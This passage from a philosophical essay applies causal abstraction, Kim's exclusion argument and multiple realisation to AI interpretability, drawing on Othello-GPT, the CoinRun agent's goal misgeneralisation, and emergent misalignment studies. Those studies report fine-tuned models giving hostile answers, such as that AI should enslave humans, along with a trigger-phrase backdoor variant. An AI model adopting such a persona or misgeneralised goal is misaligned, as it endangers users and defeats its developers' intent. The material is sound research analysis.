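| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 10) | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 5) | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| (5, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Here it is 100% for network 1 and 25% for network 2. There are usually too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a random sample.

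A perfect score over all pairs also shows that S is a good summary. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) both make S equal to 9, though they may produce different activations. If S captures everything that matters at this step, using either input as the source must have the same effect on the output.

An inner variable can be spread across several units. Suppose a network has two units, u = S + c and v = S − c, and outputs u. Neither unit equals S, but half of u + v does. With the base input (1, 2, 3), u is 6 and v is 0. To change S to 9 and keep c at 3, we set u to 12 and v to 6, and the output becomes 12. Copying u from the source input (4, 5, 6) would give 15, because this would change c as well.

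Real networks often spread variables across units in this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in particular groups of units, but they found them after rotating a layer's activations, a linear change of coordinates. Similarly, each square in Othello-GPT corresponds to a direction across many activations.

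### When too many algorithms fit

Causal abstraction depends on how the network is mapped to the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are that the network already gives the right outputs, that it is large enough to fit the algorithm, and that its layers lose almost no information. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but Sutter and colleagues argue that this requires a further assumption about how networks encode information, which the theory itself doesn't justify.

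Linear mappings don't always give a single answer either. Suppose a network copies a, b and c to three units and adds all three in one last step. We can describe the first two units by their sum and difference instead of by a and b. If we then change the sum from 3 to 9 and keep the difference fixed, the output rises by 6, exactly as (a + b) + c predicts. But we can do the same with b and c, so a + (b + c) also gets a perfect score, even though the network computes neither sum before the last step.

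In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with 159 different perfect mappings between them. The team also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone. When they trained many such networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had only one perfect mapping.

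Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Large language models learn many tasks, so the problem might be less severe for them, but Méloux and colleagues say anyone who believes this has to show it. They also tested the last few layers of a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts that could each do the work of those layers.

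If two algorithms both correctly predict what happens when we change the network, we can use either to control it. Someone who only wants control can therefore reasonably do without a unique explanation, but that leaves open whether the network really works out a + b first.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very complicated mapping is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense of "implement", because the mapping still specifies in principle how to change the network to get any result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense is a good explanation of what it does. We usually see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and a good explanation helps us predict what the model will do with new inputs or after further training.

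Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, we can expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. The same prediction about a network is justified only if the new pictures produce the right values of the same inner variables. A mapping contrived to fit the old inputs gives little reason to expect that they will.

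By this standard, the inner board explains Othello-GPT's legal moves quite well. The mapping is simple, since each edit adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers. Edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues gave weaker support on their own, because a more flexible probe makes a contrived match easier to find. Vafa and colleagues found that the board is a much poorer guide to how the model learns new tasks. For the network that copies its three inputs, neither way of grouping the sum helps us predict its answer to any new question, so neither explains much.

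Geiger and colleagues also connect this to representation. On the account they use, an inner state represents something if it carries information about it, if the system uses that information, and if the state can be wrong. The inner board seems to meet all three conditions. Probes can read it, edits to it change the predicted moves, and after an edit it shows a disc that is not on the real board. (Whether researchers can find goals in a model in the same way is a question for the agent in a grid world.)

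None of this requires an irreducible power. Interchange interventions test whether the network's ordinary arithmetic, starting from the swapped values, produces the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect score means the arithmetic already accounts for every output the algorithm predicts.

### Changing a whole without changing its parts

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's original definition doesn't allow high-level causes. Under that definition, an intervention on the inner board must not affect the moves by any route that bypasses the board. But the board supervenes on the activations, so nobody can turn E6 from white to black without changing some activations, and those activations themselves affect the moves. Every edit to the board would then break the rule, and so would every intervention on a mind, an economy or the temperature of a gas.

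Woodward replied by revising the definition so that researchers must control for separate causes of the outcome, but not for the lower-level states on which the variable supervenes. Scientists already work this way. They accept experiments on the effects of heating a gas even though heating also makes the molecules move faster. Baumgartner answered that, under the revised definition, no experiment can show whether a high-level variable causes the outcome or merely accompanies the activations that cause it.

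He is right that no edit to Othello-GPT could make this distinction. But that is a problem only if "the board caused the move" means that the board contributed something beyond the activations. On the interventionist reading, the statement means that the move would have been different if the board had been different, and the edits are good evidence for that.

An edit can also change something besides the intended variable. The numbers added to change E6 might disturb the encoding of a neighbouring square, or favour certain moves directly. Chawla and colleagues accept that editing all eight layers at once may change more than necessary. Méloux and colleagues worry that an edit may activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, giving a false picture of how the network usually works. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because the swapped values come from real inputs, though their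 combination with the rest of the network's state may be new. Unlike Baumgartner's problem, these faults can be tested experimentally, for example by checking whether the other squares still read correctly after an edit.

Felipe Romero applied a similar argument to claims that a whole causes changes in its own parts. When researchers act on a whole mechanism, he argued, they act on its parts at the same time, so the change in the parts is not an effect of the change in the whole. For example, turning E6 black at layer five is itself a change to the activations of layer five. That change then affects layer six and the predicted moves.

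The same limit applies to Kistler's view that parts act only through a property of the whole, and that the parts determine this property. He cannot support this view by changing the property while the parts stay the same. To show that the board has an irreducible power, an experiment would have to change the predicted move while leaving every activation as it was. This is impossible, because the same weights and activations always give the same prediction when the order of the arithmetic is fixed.

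## The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin: does a goal cause anything?

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes the model's moves, but its activations already determine those moves. Jaegwon Kim argued that in such a case a higher-level property like the represented board cannot also be a cause, unless it is identical with something at the lower level. His argument applies to goals as well. An agent in the game CoinRun was meant to collect a coin but learned to run to the right. The natural explanation is that it went past the coin because it wanted to reach the right-hand end, but Kim's argument casts doubt on whether that goal caused the behavior.

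### The coin in a new place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it from the screen image (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outcomes and adjusts the network's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

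The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it rewards in training. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not reinforce one more than the other.

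Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

The agent is more accurately described as wanting to keep moving right than as wanting to reach the right-hand end. Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

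Training also used a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. These estimates guide changes to the part that picks the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. They were highest when the agent was touching the wall, not after it had gone through. So the critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall, while the part that picks the moves had learned to go right. Below, "the goal" means whatever in the network makes the agent keep moving right.

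Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward or if it is following a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. They tested this on made-up paths in a small grid. When the paths always led to where the target used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from a goal-pursuing agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths imitating an agent that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation would take too long for a game like CoinRun.

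### Later work on goal misgeneralisation

The experiment is more than five years old, and the network was small enough to train in about 30 hours on one graphics chip. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

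In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran their own version of the test and scored it differently. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, a standard agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, because coins often lay in its path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at surviving. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The team's proprietary method raised the figure to 71.70%, after a person chose between two candidate goals that it had generated.

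The agent may have had no internal record of the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a helper program to decide at each step whether to call in an expert agent to replace the misgeneralising one. A helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the misgeneralising agent's activations called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The team infers that the activations do not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, since a helper can fail to use information that the activations contain. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a slight effect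 on it.

The 2% figure is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games in which a mouse moves around a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal until somewhere between 1% and 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. This happens because an agent with the wrong goal loses reward only on the levels that distinguish the two. If these are one in a thousand, it loses at most a thousandth of the maximum reward, and imperfect training may never correct so small a loss. Having a program keep choosing the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score usually helped.

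Goals can also predict what an agent does in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. For each agent they gave every object a score, so that

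chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. Scores based on three-quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between these objects. The agents often kept their goals from the first stage of training after the second.

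### The exclusion argument

Successful prediction does not show that a goal is a cause, because a barometer also predicts storms. For the agent that jumped over a coin and carried on to the right, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's goal supervenes on its weights and activations.
2. The weights and activations suffice for each move.
3. The goal is not identical with the weights and activations.
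4. Effects do not regularly have two separate causes that are each sufficient for them.
5. So the goal causes none of the agent's moves.

The base in premise 1 must also include how the network's outputs control the game, because the same network would run left if someone swapped the left and right buttons. Premise 2 applies causal closure to a network, taking as given the screen image and any random numbers the program uses to pick a move. The usual support for premise 3 is that different weights can produce the same goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in several agents trained from different random weights.

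Premise 4 allows for exceptions. Two people might throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. This does happen, but it would be very strange if every action of every agent had two sufficient causes in this way.

The argument resembles Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's argument about dispositions, but it covers any higher-level property that depends on a lower-level one, including inner states like the Othello board. It also covers higher-level effects, such as a readiness to jump, which the goal might cause even if it causes no movements. Kim would answer that this readiness has its own base in the activations, and that the goal could cause it only by causing that base, which earlier activations already do.

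As Wilson presents it, Kim's argument shows that several plausible claims conflict, including the claims that higher-level features are real and that they have effects, so we must give up at least one. Kim himself did not believe that goals cause nothing. Eliminativists deny that goals are real, and epiphenomenalists deny that they have effects. Both can still use goals to predict behaviour, but they must say that "it went past the coin because it wanted to go right" is false as a causal explanation. Dualists deny that goals depend on anything physical, which is hard to believe of a goal that training produced by adjusting weights.

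### The goal as a state of the network

Kim himself rejected premise 3. On his view, the goal is whatever state of the network fills the goal's causal role, much as the small network's ability to add is the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. The goal and that state are then the same cause, so they do not compete.

One problem is that two agents with different weights do not strictly share a goal, since "wants to go right" refers to a different state in each. This problem is more serious for the models that turned hostile. It is also hard to say which state the goal is. It cannot be all the weights, because some of them help the agent avoid monsters, and the agent could learn to avoid different monsters while still wanting to go right. The experiments on CoinRun did not locate the part of the network that constitutes the goal.

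Researchers have come closer with a network that looks for cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, or grids of activations, that appear to track where the cheese is. By editing just one of them, the researchers could steer the agent towards squares they chose. The average score over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647, where 1 would mean that the agent was certain to take the path to the chosen square. Editing all 11 channels raised the score to 0.695, and moving the cheese itself raised it further, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. If this agent's goal is a state of its network, then researchers have found part of that state but not yet all of it.

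### Fewer powers instead of new ones

Sydney Shoemaker and Wilson keep the goal distinct from its base and reject premise 4 for pairs of this kind. They hold that a higher-level property has some of the powers of its base and no others. The exact state of the CoinRun network has many powers, such as making the agent run right, making one unit's activation 0.31 instead of 0.32, and producing a particular number in a researcher's log. The goal has only some of these powers, including the power to make the agent run right. When the agent runs right, a single power is at work, and it belongs to both the goal and the network's exact state. Similarly, when a goalkeeper's hand stops a ball, the goalkeeper stops it too, but the ball is stopped only once. In the case of the two rocks, by contrast, two separate powers are at work.

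Wilson builds two definitions of emergence on this idea. In both, a higher-level feature S depends on a base feature P that occurs at the same time.

- **Weak emergence:** S has some, but not all, of the powers of P.
- **Strong emergence:** S has at least one power that is not identical with any power of P.

P is a feature of the whole arrangement of parts, so a power that the parts have only in combination does not count as new. Wilson's weak emergence, unlike Bedau's, does not depend on how hard it is to derive the behaviour of the whole. She argues that no third kind of emergence is possible, because if S had exactly the same powers as P, it would make no causal contribution of its own. To be distinct, S must therefore have more powers than P or fewer.

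Wilson argues that a property can be a cause in its own right by having fewer powers than the state that realizes it, because the smaller set can match what makes a difference to the effect. For example, the agent would still have run past the coin if the network's exact state had been slightly different.

Critics such as John Heil and Alyssa Ney object that the overlap in powers doesn't show that the goal is a further property. "Wants to go right" might just be a loose description that fits many similar network states. Wilson replies that goals and the like appear to be real, so critics need a positive reason to deny that they are. She says she does not aim to refute reductionists, only to show that their opponents have a consistent position.

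Another objection is that if the goal has only some of the base's powers, it might be just one component of the base. Shoemaker rules this out by definition. Wilson prefers to compare a higher-level property and its base to red and scarlet, since scarlet is a specific way of being red, not redness plus another ingredient. Even if the critics were right, the goal would still be a cause, because a component of the network's state can cause things.

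The subset view does not require realism about powers. Wilson uses "power" to mean only the contribution a feature makes to what a thing does, and a Humean can understand that contribution as a regularity.

### What would have made a difference?

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to cause the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so its redness is the better candidate for the cause. Yablo thought that mental states are related to their physical bases as red is to scarlet, and that such pairs do not compete as causes. He therefore also rejects premise 4 for them.

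In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a similar idea with two conditions. For the goal to be the cause of the agent's going past the coin, both of these must be true:

- In similar situations where the agent has the goal, it goes past the coin.
- In similar situations where it lacks the goal, it does not.

We can apply the same test to the exact weights. Many changes to a network's weights don't change its behaviour at all. The unit from the first section received 3 and 4 over connections with weights 2 and −1, and passed on 2. If it sends this over a connection with weight 5, it contributes 10 to the next unit. If we double the incoming weights to 4 and −2 and halve the outgoing weight to 2.5, the unit passes on 4 and still contributes 4 × 2.5 = 10. The same holds for any other input, so someone could do this to every such unit in the middle of the network without changing any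 of the agent's moves. Adding a billionth to one weight would change the numbers, but usually by far too little to change the agent's route.

The exact weights fail List and Menzies's second condition, because without them the agent might well have had equivalent weights and still gone past the coin. The goal seems to meet the condition, because if training had produced an agent that went for coins, that agent would probably have stopped for this one. On their account, the goal is the cause and the exact weights are not, which reverses Kim's conclusion in this case. List and Menzies can accept that the weights suffice for each move, but they deny that whatever suffices for an effect is its cause.

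The result depends on which effect we want to explain. Suppose the agent had a 0.8312 probability of jumping at a certain moment, and we want to know why the probability was not 0.8313. Then the exact weights matter, and "it wanted to go right" does not explain the difference.

Whether the goal made a difference also depends on what we imagine in its place. An agent trained with some randomly placed coins might have gone to the coin, but an agent that wanted to reach the wall would have gone past it, as this one did. Compared with wanting to reach the wall, wanting to keep moving right made no difference at the coin, though it did at the passable wall. List and Menzies require us to consider the most similar situations in which the goal is absent, but there is no agreed way to measure which of two possible networks is more similar to the actual one. This is the main weakness of their account.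 In practice researchers choose a comparison, and they should state it. Langosco and colleagues in effect did so by comparing agents trained with and without randomly placed coins, although changing the training may have changed more than the goal.

Kim objected instead that depending on something is different from being produced by it, and that people act on their wishes only if the wishes produce their actions. If production is a separate relation, then a series of additions and multiplications produces each of the agent's moves, and the goal can help produce them only if it is part of those operations or identical with them. But the explanation "because it wanted to go right" seems to require only dependence. Someone who accepts it expects the agent to run past other coins too, and expects an agent with a different goal to behave differently. Those expectations can be right whether or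 not the goal produces anything in Kim's sense.

### Two harmless causes, or one new power

Some philosophers accept that the goal and the weights are both sufficient causes and don't see this as a problem. Karen Bennett has suggested a test for the troublesome kind of double causation, which asks whether the effect would still have happened with either cause alone. We can suppose that either rock hit the window without the other, and the window would still have broken. To apply the test to the agent, we would have to suppose that it had the same weights, activations and controls but not the goal. If that is impossible, the test can't be applied, and the agent's case is not like the rocks.

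This reply rejects premise 4, and it depends on how strong the link is between the goal and its base. Suppose the goal accompanied the weights only because of an additional law of nature, as van Cleve says of emergent properties. It would then make sense to ask what the agent would have done without the goal. The arithmetic would be unchanged, so the agent would have made the same moves, and the goal would be superfluous. But the link seems to be stronger for the CoinRun agent, because "the goal" is whatever in the network makes the agent keep moving right, and no further law is needed to connect the goal to the weights.

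A defender of strong emergence rejects premise 2 instead and says that the weights and activations are not enough to cause the agent's moves. In Wilson's terms, the goal would have a power that the weights and activations lack, or that they have only because they give rise to the goal. This avoids double causation, but some of the agent's moves would then have to differ from the ones the network's arithmetic gives. The agent's run past the coin is not evidence that any did.

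### From activations to transistors

If the exclusion argument works against goals, it may also work against much else. A unit's activation depends on voltages in a chip, and these suffice for whatever the chip does next. By the same reasoning, the transistors would cause what the chip does and the activation would cause nothing. But transistors depend on electrons and atoms, so they would cause nothing either. Ned Block pointed out that if physics has no lowest level, every level would lose its causal powers to the one below it, and nothing would cause anything.

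Kim's first answer was that the argument concerns two properties of the same thing, a role and the state that fills it, and not a whole and its parts. A ten-kilogram table can tip a scale set for that weight, which none of its parts can do alone. A group of neurons likewise has powers that no single neuron has. Wholes therefore keep their powers even though they consist of smaller things. Kim did not think these powers went beyond those of the parts in their arrangement. His second answer was that identity stops causal powers from draining from one level to the next. If having a certain higher-level property just is having parts arranged in a certain way, there is only one cause.

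The answer about wholes and parts works well for neurons in a brain, which are physical cells made of smaller things, but less well for the "neurons" of an artificial network. A unit's activation is a number in a computer's memory, and the computer may store it in different places at different times. Having an activation of 2 is therefore a role that many physical states can fill, just as wanting to go right is. Kim's argument applies to such roles, so he has to say instead that the activation is, on this occasion, identical to a certain pattern of voltages.

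That is reasonable, but one can say the same about the goal. If the goal causes nothing because the activations already cause the behavior, then the activations cause nothing either, because the voltages already cause it. If the activations still count as causes because they are identical to the voltages, the goal can count as a cause because it is identical to features of the network. Engineers know which voltages store which number, while nobody knows exactly which features of the CoinRun network make up its goal, but this gap in our knowledge doesn't show that activations are causes and goals are not. So it is hard to defend the common remark that an agent's weights did something and its goal did not, since the reason for denying that the goal is a cause would apply to the weights as well.

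### Which replies need an irreducible power?

| Reply | What it rejects | Is the goal a cause of the moves? | Does it need an irreducible power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Kim) | Premise 3 | Yes, as a state of the network | No |
| Subset of powers (Shoemaker, Wilson) | Premise 4 | Yes, through some of the network's powers | No |
| Proportionality (Yablo) | Premise 4 | Yes, as the cause that best fits the effect | No |
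| Difference-making (List and Menzies) | That whatever suffices is a cause | Yes, if the moves depend on it | No |
| Harmless double causation (Bennett) | Premise 4 | Yes, together with the weights | No |
| Strong emergence | Premise 2 | Yes, through a new power | Yes |
| Epiphenomenalism | Nothing | No | No |

List and Menzies's account suits the CoinRun agent best, because researchers can test what it requires by changing the level or the training. It can be combined with the subset view, which explains how the goal and the weights can both contribute to the behavior without competing. The identity view is simpler, but it would be more useful if someone had found the internal state that is supposed to be the goal. On any of these views, "it went past the coin because it wanted to keep moving right" can be a true causal explanation even though the weights and activations supply all the causal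 power. Only strong emergence requires the goal to have a causal power of its own.

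## A model made broadly hostile by insecure code: one trait in many networks

If the CoinRun agent's goal is a state of its network, as Kim held, then two agents with different weights do not strictly have the same goal. The same problem arises for hostility, a more worrying trait that researchers have produced in many language models since 2025 by further training. Developers would like to know whether a way of detecting or removing hostility in one model will work in another. That depends partly on whether the models share one trait or have different traits with the same name.

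### From insecure code to hostile answers

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's press notice for that version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

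For example, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a bored user and often chose Hitler or Stalin as an inspiring historical figure. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means unexpected. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising.

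Several comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code:** a model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment.
- **Insecure code for teaching:** when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the model showed no misalignment, although the assistant's answers were identical.
- **Less variety:** 500 different examples produced little misalignment.
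- **A trigger:** a model trained to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared was misaligned only when that phrase appeared.
- **Jailbroken models:** models whose safeguards the team had removed accepted harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model, but were less misaligned on several other tests.

The teaching version shows that training on insecure code makes the model broadly hostile only when the model learns to give such code to users who have not asked for it.

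Betley and colleagues also found the effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct advice did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and had no written examples to copy. Because a score contains very little information, they infer that training probably strengthens something already in the model.

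The size of the effect is less certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 openly available models became misaligned consistently across training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the training data. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The contrast between good and bad training data is therefore better established than any particular rate.

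### Looking for hostility in the activations

To find what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a program that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large stock, in this case 2.1 million. Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, like the one for "this square is mine" in Othello-GPT. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

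1. They ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 directions by how much their activity had increased.
2. They added a multiple of each direction to the original model's activations, to see whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the misaligned models' activations, to see whether their answers improved.
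4. They looked at the texts on which these directions were most active, to work out what each one encoded.

Ten directions passed these tests. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, and rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

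Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A toxic or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so strengthening that character reduces the error in fine-tuning and also brings out the character's other habits. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* says the link with code possibly exists because forums where people share insecure code may also discuss other crimes.

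Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes an "assistant persona" feature that is normally active at the start of the model's answers and becomes less active after training on bad advice. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that could repair a misaligned model this way could do little to make the original model misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives such weakening a larger role, proposing that safe behaviour in many subjects relies on a few shared directions, so training that weakens them in one subject also makes the model less safe in the others.

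Researchers at Anthropic found directions for character traits by a simpler method. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe it, the Anthropic team ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, and took the difference between the activations. They called the result a persona vector, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors. Others apply the same idea to the answers of a model that is already misaligned:

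v = (average activations for misaligned answers) − (average activations for aligned answers)

Real directions have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the misaligned average were (3, 1) and the aligned average were (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and subtracting v from the misaligned average would give the aligned one.

A direction found in a model can still work after the model is fine-tuned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. So the fine-tuned model still seemed to encode honesty in roughly the same way.

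### One direction or several?

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had misalignment directions with similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from the other models made them less misaligned too.

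Li and colleagues found that this agreement does not extend to insecure code. They fine-tuned the model Olmo-3.1-32B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The average similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

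This is the clearest evidence of different bases, but an average difference between two sets of answers includes every way in which they differ, such as topic and style. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the new direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the old one, even though the advice was the same. Some of the gap between the medical and insecure-code directions may therefore come from the form of the examples rather than from two kinds of hostility.

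The OpenAI results support a shared basis more strongly, since the toxic persona feature was active in both the code-trained and the advice-trained versions of GPT-4o. But the mixture of other features varied with the training data, and the code-trained model's mixture differed most from the rest. If the models share one feature but differ in others, that could explain why some methods find a shared basis and others do not.

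Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy they ranked the attention heads, the separate parts of each attention stage, by how much each contributed to the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

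| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads also worked fairly well when the researchers moved them from one copy to another. But the test used only nine questions, and all three copies had been trained on bad advice, a setting in which Soligo and colleagues had already found similar directions.

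For models with different architectures, the evidence is weaker. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different developers on the same insecure code. He counted how often they put code into answers to unrelated questions, which is a poor measure of hostility. Subtracting a Llama model's own direction reduced this from 83 of 115 answers to 32. He then used a statistical method to translate directions from one model to another. The translated directions also had large effects in half of the pairs, but random changes of the same size had effects about as large. He therefore did not find a shared direction, though a better translation might reveal one.

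### The argument from multiple realisation

In 1967 Hilary Putnam used the variety of living things to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mental kinds can be realised by different physical kinds.
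2. If a mental kind can be realised by different physical kinds, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. He thought that any long list equated with pain, such as "this state in humans, or that state in octopuses, or…", was very unlikely to be a kind that physics recognises or to appear in any physical law. Zenon Pylyshyn added an example about explanation, in which an American who has just seen a car crash runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the person saw and wants to do can predict another 1. A description of one person's nerves and muscles would not reveal this pattern, because other people would carry out the same plan through different physical events.

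To apply the argument to hostility, we have to decide how to describe the lower-level states. If we list every activation, the first premise is trivially true, because networks with layers of different sizes cannot have the same list. But we learn little about hostility from this. In *MetaOthello*, two encodings of the Othello board also looked unrelated until Chawla and colleagues rotated one, and then they matched almost perfectly. So we should ask whether hostile models still differ once we allow for such changes of coordinates.

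The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes that most theorists treat whether something is multiply realisable as an empirical question. In its examples, memory probably is and water is not. For hostility, the answer so far depends on which models one compares. Versions of one model trained on different kinds of bad advice seem to share much of the basis of their hostility. Li and colleagues' medical and insecure-code models probably do not, although both came from the same original model. Terence Horgan suggested that even one person might realise the same mental state in different ways, and the two versions of Olmo are a rough artificial counterpart.

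### Kim's replies

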